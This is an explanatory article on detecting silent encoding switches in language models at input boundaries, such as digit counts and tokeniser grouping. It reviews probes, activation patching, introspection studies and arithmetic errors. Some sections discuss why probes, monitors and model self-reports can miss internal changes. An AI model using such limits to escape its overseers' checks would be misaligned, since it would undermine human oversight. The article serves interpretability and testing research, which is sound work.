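# Detecting silent switches in a language model's internal encoding at input boundaries

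## What an internal encoding switch is and why it can go unnoticed

A language model, a program that continues text, first turns its input into lists of numbers and does all its later work on those lists. It may not make them the same way for every input. For example, it may represent two-digit and three-digit numbers differently, or handle a request differently once the user wraps it in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. An input boundary is a place where the surface of the input changes, such as when a number gains a digit, the language or format changes, or the prompt gets longer. A regime is a set of inputs that the model encodes or processes in one consistent way. An internal encoding switch, or regime switch, is a change from one regime to another at an input boundary.

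Silent encoding switches matter mostly because of testing. Test results from short English prompts carry over to long prompts or Hindi ones only if the model processes those in the same way. If the output shows no sign of a switch, the tester has no reason to suspect that the processing differs. This is a special case of distribution shift, in which a system receives inputs unlike those it was tested on.

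### Basic terms

A tokeniser splits the input into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that can be whole words, fragments of words or groups of digits. Some tokenisers split 13 into two tokens and others keep it as one.

The tokens then pass through a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes one list of numbers per token and revises it, partly by using the lists of other tokens through a mechanism called attention. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and in a mid-sized open model it holds a few thousand numbers.

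Researchers compare two hidden states by treating each as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Because cosine distance ignores length, it does not detect a switch that only stretches the arrows, so careful researchers also measure straight-line distance.

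A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. The sum, *w·h + b*, is its estimate. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the property is present in the hidden state in an easily readable form.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

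In a causal intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and observe the effect on its output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento". In activation patching, a common variant, researchers copy a hidden state from one run into another and check whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour.

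### Defining a regime switch

Let *t* be some property of the input, such as a number in the prompt, and let it vary while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Let *h(t)* be the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and *d* a distance between hidden states. A regime switch at the boundary *b* means that *h* moves further on the step across *b* than on equal steps elsewhere. As a ratio:

*R(b)* = *d*(*h*(*b*−1), *h*(*b*)) ÷ the average of *d*(*h*(*t*−1), *h*(*t*)) over steps that do not cross *b*

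A value near 1 indicates that *b* is an ordinary point, while a value well above 1 suggests that the model follows one rule up to *b* and another beyond it.

It only suggests this, because hidden states never move perfectly evenly. If the step from 99 to 100 is large, the cause could be the added digit, or it could be that 100 is a round number that appears in text far more often than 99. A matched control is the same measurement taken where there is no boundary but as much else as possible is the same. Here, the step from 199 to 200 would be a good control, because it also ends on a round number but adds no digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports ratios of 1.42 to 2.29 at the boundary 10 across six small open models. The ratios at the control value 15 were only 0.92 to 1.07, which ties the jump to the boundary.

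"Equal steps" are hard to define for text. A thermometer can pass through every temperature between 9 and 10 degrees, but there is no text between "9" and "10". Tokens come from a finite vocabulary, and Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that infinitely many continuous functions pass through the same sentence. They got meaningful answers when they fed a model artificial inputs that lie between two tokens, but no user can type such inputs. The survey *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that small moves in the space of token representations match no well-defined change of text and can shift the meaning disproportionately.

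So somebody has to choose an ordering and a distance, and the choice affects the result. The steps from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100 are equal on a plain number line, but on a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, the first is about ten times as long as the second. The choice can even decide which inputs are neighbours. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) uses triplets such as 331, 231 and 357. As a string of characters, 331 is closer to 231, because only one digit differs, but as a quantity it is closer to 357. When the researchers asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were, a blend of the two distances explained about 73% of the variation, more than either alone, so neither is simply the right one for a language model.

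Numbers have an obvious order, but there is no natural sequence of steps from English to Hindi. A researcher can build one, for instance by translating a prompt word by word. Another option is to compare the distance between an English prompt and its Hindi translation with the distance between two English paraphrases, which serve as the matched control. Whether two paraphrases differ as much as a sentence and its translation is a matter of judgement, so claims of a switch at a language or format boundary are less well supported than claims about digits.

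### Geometry, computation and behaviour

The ratio *R(b)* concerns the geometry of hidden states, meaning where they lie relative to one another. A model's computation is the steps its layers take to get from input to answer, and its behaviour is its output. It is easy to mistake a change in one of these three for a change in another.

The geometry of a model's hidden states can change while its computation stays the same. Suppose a model sorts hotel reviews into good and bad, and typing a review in capitals shifts all its hidden states by a fixed amount. If no later layer uses the shift, the sorting proceeds exactly as before. The computation can also change without changing the model's behaviour. For example, a model that converts kilometres to miles might recall memorised answers for two-digit distances and calculate the answers for three-digit ones, getting both right. Finally, behaviour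 can jump even when the geometry changes smoothly. A model that labels parcels "light" or "heavy" may have hidden states that move evenly from 15 to 25 kilograms, with a cut-off in its final step that flips the label at 20.

These examples are invented, but the gaps between the levels also exist in real networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed the gap between geometry and the input-output function in the simplest networks with a hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W₁* to get the hidden state, then multiplies that by *W₂* to get the output *W₂W₁x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W₁* with *QW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂Q⁻¹* rotates and stretches the hidden states but leaves the output the same, because *Q⁻¹Q* cancels. In one demonstration, the researchers arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape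 of an elephant without affecting performance on the task.

That argument compares two networks, but the same analysis also covers a regime switch, which happens inside one network with fixed weights. In some networks with the lowest possible error, a property of the input that is irrelevant to the task changes the hidden state, and the output weights cancel the effect. The number of digits in a price could be such a property. However, Braun and colleagues also showed that networks robust to noise in their weights must use task-specific representations. It is unclear how far these results apply to large transformers, because the proofs are for two-layer linear networks, supported by simulations of nonlinear ones.

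In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model needs, this time in actual, though very small, transformers. They trained models on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but deleting the directions that carried depth barely reduced the models' accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link. Further interventions suggested that the depth information does help to steer that attention link, but the probe alone would not have shown that accuracy depended far more on the link than on the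 depth directions.

A large *R(b)* is therefore evidence only about geometry. Evidence about computation requires interventions, which have their own weaknesses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can carry correlated variables along with the intended one and can create hidden states that the model never produces by itself. The second risk is hard to avoid at a regime boundary, because a state copied from one regime into the other reaches layers that have never received that encoding in that setting. If the output then collapses, the collapse may reflect this mismatch rather than the state's normal role.

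Switches in behaviour are the easiest to observe, but even these can take many samples to detect. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) prompted the Pythia family of models with only an integer and compared the text that followed. The output changed abruptly between the integers 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokeniser, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. The researchers found the change by generating 10,280 continuations for each integer, and a user who saw only one continuation could not have noticed it.

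### What makes a switch silent

A regime switch is silent when the system raises no error, average accuracy barely changes, and the model does not report the switch.

A switch inside the network almost never causes an error. A transformer applies the same kinds of matrix operations to any token sequence within its length limit, and none of those operations checks whether the encoding has changed.

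Average accuracy can stay level despite a switch for two reasons. The switch may be harmless, with correct answers on both sides of the boundary. In Cacioli's study, four of the six models compared numbers across the boundary almost without error. Or the harm may be real but rare. If 2% of requests lie beyond a boundary, and accuracy is 75% there and 95% everywhere else, overall accuracy is 94.6%, a dip of 0.4 points that would look like noise on a dashboard. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring accuracy separately on each side of the boundary, which requires knowing where the boundary is.

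Asking a model may not reveal a switch. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the hidden states of eight open models and asked each whether anything in its computation had changed. The experiment included sham runs with no alteration as a control, because otherwise a model that always answered yes would have looked like a perfect detector. The answers separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is close to chance. Yet a linear probe on the same hidden states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model trained specifically to report such alterations got every test case right. So the untrained models lacked a way to use this information in their answers. A switch may still affect a model's confidence when it doesn't change the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the untrained models, the yes-or-no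 answer never varied, but the model's confidence in it distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports experiments in which Claude models described their internal states accurately, though inconsistently. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model monitoring itself. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its internal states. Four open models often classified these trials as tampering too, which suggests that their reports track whether something is unusual. If that is right, self-report is probably a poor way to detect regime switches, because a three-digit number is not unusual. This inference is tentative, since both Ferrara and Singh and colleagues studied changes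 imposed from outside, whereas a regime switch is part of the model's normal operation.

In one example from normal operation, Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. Claude's explanation instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model that switched methods between two-digit and three-digit sums could therefore give the same schoolbook explanation for both.

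### Learned switches and built-in ones

Some switches arise in training without anyone choosing them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the model Gemma 3 to separate true answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Within a few turns, the probe's reading had flipped, placing false answers where true ones had been. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data did not fix this. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the reading still inverted for questions on that topic but stayed roughly stable for general science questions. The change built up over several turns, so it has no sharp boundary like the one between 99 and 100, but as with a sharp switch, the probe is reliable only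 in the regime that supplied its training examples.

Engineers put other switches in deliberately. A system may treat position in the text differently once a prompt passes a set length, or send some requests to a different model. The tokeniser falls in between. Its builders decide how it splits text before the model's training starts, but the model learns how to process the resulting tokens, so nobody designs the effect of a split on the hidden states. An operator can look up a built-in threshold in the code or configuration, though an outside user usually can't. Both can find a learned switch only by measurement, because it isn't written down anywhere.

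## How a number's encoding changes with its number of digits

The best-measured learned switch occurs where a number gains a digit. In six small open models, hidden states change abruptly between one-digit and two-digit numbers, and again between two-digit and three-digit numbers. The models may use different encodings on either side of each boundary, or a single encoding in which several parts happen to change together at 10 and 100. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what a hidden state stores about a number.

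### What a hidden state stores about a number

One thing it stores is the digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fed the numbers up to 2,000 to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe turns the hidden state into a point on a circle, where the digit *t* belongs at

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

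The ten digits are arranged in order around the circle, so 9 is next to 0 and 5 is opposite 0. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers held back from training in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for most other number bases had an accuracy below about 20%. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. They moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had the model add 0 to the number. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit to a straight-line code for the whole value worked less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles affect the output, but given the low rate of exact hits, the model may also use other codes.

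One of these other codes represents a number's size. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number. In Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. With an error of 2.3%, a probe can tell 300 from 350 but not from 301. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) had already used similar probes on numbers of two to ten digits. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between hidden states for values from 1 to 1,000. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at every layer in the main analysis.

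A digit circle is a sine wave paired with a cosine wave, both with a period of ten, and number representations also contain waves of other periods. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. A probe built from sine waves could read numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy in most of the settings tested. The models split longer numbers into pieces, one per token. In a small Llama model, the probe could also read the second-to-last piece from the last token's hidden state, with 99% accuracy. But accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and it was close to zero for the fifth piece back.

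*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from this pattern. Waves alone are also weak evidence that a model has a usable digit code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer trained on the same data, but a probe could read the last digit from the LSTM no better than chance.

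The hidden state also reflects how a number is spelled. Marjieh and colleagues found that models' ratings of how similar two numbers are reflect both spelling and quantity, in a blend that shifts with context. They measured spelling difference by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one number into the other. In a plain prompt, this measure alone explained about 21% of the variation in the ratings. It explained 31% when the researchers wrapped each number in "str()", which marks text in the programming language Python, and still explained 16% with "int()", which marks a whole number.

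These codes differ in whether they predict a jump from 9 to 10. A pure size code predicts none, because on a logarithmic scale the step from 9 to 10 is slightly shorter than the step from 8 to 9. A digit code predicts a jump because going from 9 to 10 changes two digits, while going from 8 to 9 changes only one. A spelling code predicts one too, since changing "9" to "10" takes two edits and changing "99" to "100" takes three. But the digit and spelling codes also predict a jump from 19 to 20, where the number of digits stays the same.

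### Cacioli's test at 10 and 100

Cacioli's study, which measured the jump, covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Five are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. The sixth is the base version of Llama-3-8B, which lacks that extra training.

Cacioli placed each whole number from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged the model's hidden states for that number over four sentences. At each layer, this gave one point per number and 136 distances between pairs of numbers. A second set of thirteen values from 70 to 130 covered the boundary at 100. Two control sets, 11 to 19 and 130 to 170, had pretend boundaries at 15 and 150.

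The main test compared two formulas for the distance between the numbers *x* and *y*:

Smooth: *d*(*x*, *y*) = |log *x* − log *y*|

With a boundary: *d*(*x*, *y*) = |log *x* − log *y*| + *B*(*x*, *y*)

*B* is 1 if the numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise. Cacioli fixed the value 1 in advance rather than fitting it to the data. He scored each formula by its rank correlation with the measured distances, which is 1 if the formula orders all the pairs correctly from closest to furthest.

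Adding 1 makes a large difference on this scale. With natural logarithms, 4 and 9 are 0.81 apart and 10 and 20 are 0.69 apart, while the addition raises the distance between 9 and 10 from 0.11 to 1.11. The second formula therefore gives every pair that straddles the boundary a larger distance than any pair that does not, and puts 9 further from 10 than from 4. Although crude, it beat the smooth formula in all six models, at both boundaries and at every layer in the main analysis.

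| Model | Tokens in 9 and in 10 | Gain in correlation at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at control 150 | Extra variance explained at 10 | Can name the category at 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 5.0% | No |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | 6.7% | Test uninformative |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 and 3 | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | 14.5% | No |
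| Gemma-2-9B | 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | 17.4% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 7.9% | Yes, 1 to 2 steps late |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | 26.7% | No |

The "extra variance" column comes from a second test, a regression that predicts the distances themselves. Beyond what log-distance explained, whether a pair straddled the boundary explained another 5% to 27% of the variation, averaged over layers.

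Cacioli also tried multiplying the distance of straddling pairs instead of adding to it. The fixed addition fitted better at most layers in five models, while the tuned Llama's layers were split between the two. A model would produce a fixed addition if it attached a "two digits" marker to an otherwise unchanged code. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for digits and words. The numerals 1 to 9 and the words "one" to "nine" occupy separate regions, but the numbers have much the same relative positions in both. So an encoding can jump to a new position without disturbing how the model relates numbers to each other.

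The control at 15 supports the boundary interpretation more strongly than the control at 150. Adding a boundary at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, while adding one at 150 improved it slightly. Cacioli calls the gains at 150 far smaller than those at 10, but this isn't true of the tuned Llama, which gained 0.017 at 150 and 0.023 at 10.

Cacioli used temperature to test whether a boundary in meaning is enough to produce a jump in the encoding. The values ran from −20 to 100 °C, with the boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. Adding this boundary made the fit worse in every model, which Cacioli takes as evidence that the jump comes from the written form of the number rather than from a learned category. This control is weak because "hot" is a vague category and the temperatures on each side of 22 °C vary in digit count. If digit count matters as much as Cacioli claims, that variation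 would worsen the fit of any boundary that isn't at a change in digit count.

The last control replaced the numbers with seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave no order, a boundary in the middle of the list made almost no difference to the fit. When the prompt first listed the words in order, the models arranged them in sequence, and a boundary improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017. Cacioli describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller than the effect at 10, but by the study's own figures it is about half that effect in the tuned Llama and in Qwen. In those two models, an ordered list without any digits can therefore produce a good part of the gain at 10.

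### The neighbour-distance ratio

The neighbour-distance ratio, *R(b)*, uses only adjacent numbers and is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that a hidden state moves by these invented distances as a number goes from 6 to 12 in steps of one:

0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.22, 0.11, 0.10

The fourth distance, from 9 to 10, is 0.22. The other five average 0.104, so the ratio is about 2.1.

A control needs its own range of numbers. If a researcher used the step from 10 to 11 as the control but kept the large step from 9 to 10 among the comparison steps, the ratio would be 0.11 ÷ 0.126, or about 0.87, and an ordinary step would look unusually short. Cacioli's control set of 11 to 19 avoids this by leaving out the large step.

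The measured ratios at 10 ranged from 1.42 for Phi to 2.29 for Mistral. A model with a single code based purely on size would produce a ratio of about 1.05 from 4 to 20, so size alone cannot explain the jump.

Digit circles can explain some of this change. On a circle of radius 1, moving from one digit to the next covers a distance of 0.62. Going from 8 to 9 takes one such move, but going from 9 to 10 takes two, because the units digit moves from 9 to 0 and the tens digit from 0 to 1. If the two circles lie at right angles, the total distance from 9 to 10 is √2 × 0.62, or 0.87, which is about 1.4 times the distance from 8 to 9. At 15 the ratio would be 1, because only the units digit changes.

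This calculation is idealised, since it assumes circles of equal size and treats 9 as 09. But it shows that an ordinary carry, like the one from 19 to 20, would produce Phi's ratio of 1.42 without a change of encoding. A carry alone doesn't seem to explain Mistral's ratio of 2.29. Comparing the step from 9 to 10 with the step from 19 to 20 would show how much of the jump is due to the extra digit.

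### What else changes at 10 and 100

In most of the models, a number gains a token when it gains a digit. Llama is the exception because its tokeniser has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the token count doesn't change at 10 or 100. Both versions of Llama still show the jump, so a jump doesn't require a change in token count. The evidence is much stronger at 100, where the tuned version gained 0.319 against 0.017 at the control, than at 10.

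Cacioli concludes that extra tokens still amplify the effect. The figures at 10 fit this loosely. The two Llama versions, which gain no token there, have the smallest share of extra variance, but Qwen, which does gain one, is barely above them. The figures at 100 do not fit, because both Llamas gained more than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 partly to a rise in token count "for all tested tokenisers", but the study's supplementary table shows no rise for Llama. Llama's count first rises at 1,000, so comparing a test there with the one at 100 would help isolate the effect of an extra token.

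The first digit is harder to rule out as an explanation. From 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130, every number at or above the boundary (10 or 100) begins with 1, except 20, and no number below it does. In both control sets, every number begins with 1. A model that grouped numbers by their first digit would therefore pass Cacioli's test at 10 and 100 and show little or no effect at 15 and 150. Numbers from 170 to 230 would make a better control, because the first digit changes at 200 but the number of digits does not.

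Both boundaries also fall on round numbers, which are unusually common in text. Models also treat round numbers differently in their output. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), several models gave investment advice without web search, and 89% to 100% of the percentages they proposed were multiples of 5. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, but base models do not. This avoidance probably does not cause the jump, since the base and tuned versions of Llama have similar geometry. The frequency of round numbers in text could still contribute, and the controls only partly exclude it: 15 is less round than 10, and 150 is less round than 100.

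The roundness of 10 is a bigger problem for the neighbour-distance ratio than for the main test. If only the hidden state for 10 were unusual, the distances from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 would both be large, but the distance from 8 to 12 would be unaffected. The main test covers 66 pairs that straddle the boundary, and only six of them include 10.

Cacioli reports an effect at 100 that is 3.9 to 12.7 times the effect at 10. This does not show that the jump itself is bigger, because adding a boundary had far more room to improve the fit near 100. Between 4 and 20, the smooth formula already did well, with correlations of up to 0.60 in Phi and 0.79 to 0.93 in the other models. The numbers from 70 to 130 span a much narrower range on a logarithmic scale, 0.62 units instead of 1.61, and the smooth formula's correlations there were only 0.14 to 0.44. Over the wider range from 1 to 1,000, size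 matters more than digit count. In Cacioli's companion study of Llama and Mistral, log size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and digit count explained 8% to 15%.

Even a jump with perfect controls would not prove that a model uses two codes. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) points out that distances alone cannot distinguish two sets of hidden states that use the same directions from two sets in which one is a rotated copy of the other. To tell these cases apart in Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts text and images, the researchers first found a small set of directions along which swapping values between two sums also swapped the answers. When they applied directions learned from one kind of input to sums in the other kind, the directions had on average 53% of the effect of those learned from that other kind. After a single rotation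 and rescaling, this rose to 91%. So the model uses a shared arrangement of numbers for text and images but encodes it along different directions.

The same experiment would work at 100, if we learned directions from two-digit answers and tested them on three-digit ones. Yuchi and colleagues ran a simpler version with ordinary decimals and scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both notations explained over 99% of the variation in log size. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on decimals. This poor transfer is stronger evidence of a change in encoding than a large distance would be, because it shows that a rule learned from one notation works badly on the other.

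Results from one model may not carry over to another. When Juan and colleagues kept only the most wave-like directions, those directions accounted for 84% of the full effect on answers in Llama 3.1 8B but just 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### Whether the jump affects answers

Cacioli asked the models which side of the boundary a number was on, such as whether it had one digit or two. Gemma's answers changed sharply at 10, and Qwen's changed at 11 or 12. The answers from Llama, Mistral and Phi showed no usable change, although these models' hidden states also jumped. Cacioli concludes that the geometry of a model's hidden states can contain the boundary without the model being able to report it.

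That may be right, but a model may also fail to name the category because it handles the A-or-B question format badly. Mistral mostly chose an option by its position, and Gemma's changeover point moved by more than two steps when the wording changed. In the companion study, the same version of Mistral scored 50% when asked which of two plain numbers was larger, again because it favoured one position, although it scored at least 99.9% on that kind of question in the boundary study.

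The boundary at 10 did not visibly impair comparison. The four models that could do the task, Llama-Instruct, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, chose the larger number at least 99.9% of the time. Cacioli measured confidence as the gap between a model's scores for the two options, and this gap was larger for pairs that straddled the boundary than for equally distant pairs on one side. In Llama, it averaged 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 on one side. If the jump had any effect here, it made comparison slightly easier. The study therefore offers no evidence of brittleness at 10, but the models made so few errors that the task was unlikely to reveal any. Cacioli suggests that the jump might contribute to arithmetic errors, but did not test this.

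Only one experiment tested whether the jump affects the computation, and it used only the tuned Llama. Cacioli trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then pushed hidden states along the probe's direction while the model compared numbers. At layer 5, the push changed confidence by 0.621, about 70 times the effect of a push in a random direction. The change was only 0.018 at layer 16 and 0.010 at layer 27, even though the boundary is clearest in the middle and later layers. A monitor placed where the jump is easiest to see would therefore read layers where this direction has little influence on the answer.

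One possible reason is that the push came too late and changed a state the comparison had already used. Levy and Geva made their edits at layer 3 because later layers pass information about the number on to the final token, where the model forms its answer. It is also unclear what the push changed. Numbers below 10 are smaller as well as shorter, and the probe had only seventeen averaged points to learn a direction in 4,096 dimensions, so that direction could represent size, digit count or a mixture. In the companion study, pushing Llama's layer 5 along a direction for size also shifted its comparisons, by about four times as much as a random push did.

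Other work does link longer numbers to worse answers. Marjieh and colleagues gave models a target chemical concentration and asked which of two test tubes was closer to it, with the wrong tube always sharing more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0.02% and 0.41%. Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but probes on the open models' hidden states stayed accurate. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), models that turn text into vectors for search did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

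None of these results shows a break at a particular digit count. Marjieh and colleagues compared only two lengths, and the decline that Yuchi and colleagues found extends from two-digit to nine-digit numbers. Longer numbers also tend to have more tokens, and there is more direct evidence that errors in addition follow how the tokeniser groups the digits.

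## Arithmetic errors that follow the grouping of digits into tokens

Many tokenisers split a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes the tokens 123, 456 and 7. A group's value depends on how many digits follow it, so the same token 123 represents different values in numbers of different lengths.

| Number | Groups from the left | What the token 123 counts | Groups from the right |
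|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 123, 456 | thousands | 123, 456 |
| 1234567 | 123, 456, 7 | ten-thousands | 1, 234, 567 |
| 12345678 | 123, 456, 78 | hundred-thousands | 12, 345, 678 |
| 123456789 | 123, 456, 789 | millions | 123, 456, 789 |

In a number with *d* digits, the *k*-th full group from the left has a place value of 10^(*d*−3*k*). Most language models process tokens from left to right, so a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the tokens after it. The hidden state for 123 is therefore the same in all four numbers, and the model has to work out the group's value from the tokens that follow.

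Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, produces groups that always correspond to units, thousands, millions and so on. With grouping from the left, the groups line up this way only if the number of digits is divisible by three. If a model processes aligned and unaligned numbers differently, it switches methods when a number grows from six digits to seven, and switches back at nine. Giving each digit its own token avoids uneven groups but uses more tokens.

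*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen as using one-digit tokens. Llama 3 and OpenAI's recent open models use tokens of up to three digits. For closed models, researchers have to infer the grouping from token counts. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, added digits one at a time to a number and measured its length with Anthropic's token counter. For Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, the count rose at the 1st digit and at every third digit after it, up to the 40th. That fits groups of three, but the grouping could run from the left or the right, because both give the same number of tokens.

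### What commas revealed in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to change the grouping without changing the numbers. OpenAI's tokeniser never puts a digit and a comma in the same token, so writing 8,302,080 forces it to group the digits from the right. On 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% without commas and 97.8% with them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%.

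Commas might also help because they are familiar from ordinary text or because they give the model more tokens to compute with. Singh and Strouse tested the first explanation by trying other separators, such as "#", which worked about as well. They tested the second by placing separators so that the digits were still grouped from the left, and accuracy did not recover.

Most of the errors came from sums whose answer has more digits than either of the numbers added. One example is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

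- The inputs become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6.
- The answer becomes 118, 315, 36.

Adding the first groups, with the carry from the second, gives 1183. The first answer token holds only 118, so the 3 starts the next token, followed by two digits from the second groups. GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of this kind was 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries had little effect on accuracy, which also suggests that the errors came from the mismatch in grouping rather than from the general difficulty of the sums.

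GPT-3.5 could convert between the groupings. When examples in the prompt showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the user supplied the commas. The effect of grouping was weaker in GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked each model to add 100 pairs of random numbers of that length. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

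Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. To find such errors, the researchers shifted each number by up to ten places and checked whether the first six digits of the model's answer matched those of the shifted sum. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

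In a close-carry error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. The researchers found the first wrong digit from the left, then checked the column to its right. If the digit is 1 too high and that column adds up to 9, the model carried when it should not have, as in 10 + 19 = 39. If the digit is 1 too low and that column adds up to 10, the model failed to carry, as in 11 + 19 = 20.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either pattern | Misalignment repeats every three lengths? |
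|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | No |

Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three, especially for longer numbers. Bie and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other models by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve into waves, to each model's misalignment rate as a function of length. A pattern that repeats every three digits produces a peak at a frequency of 1/3. This peak appeared in all three models that group digits in threes and in none of the models with one-digit tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted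 a number by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one digit, which is one token in each case.

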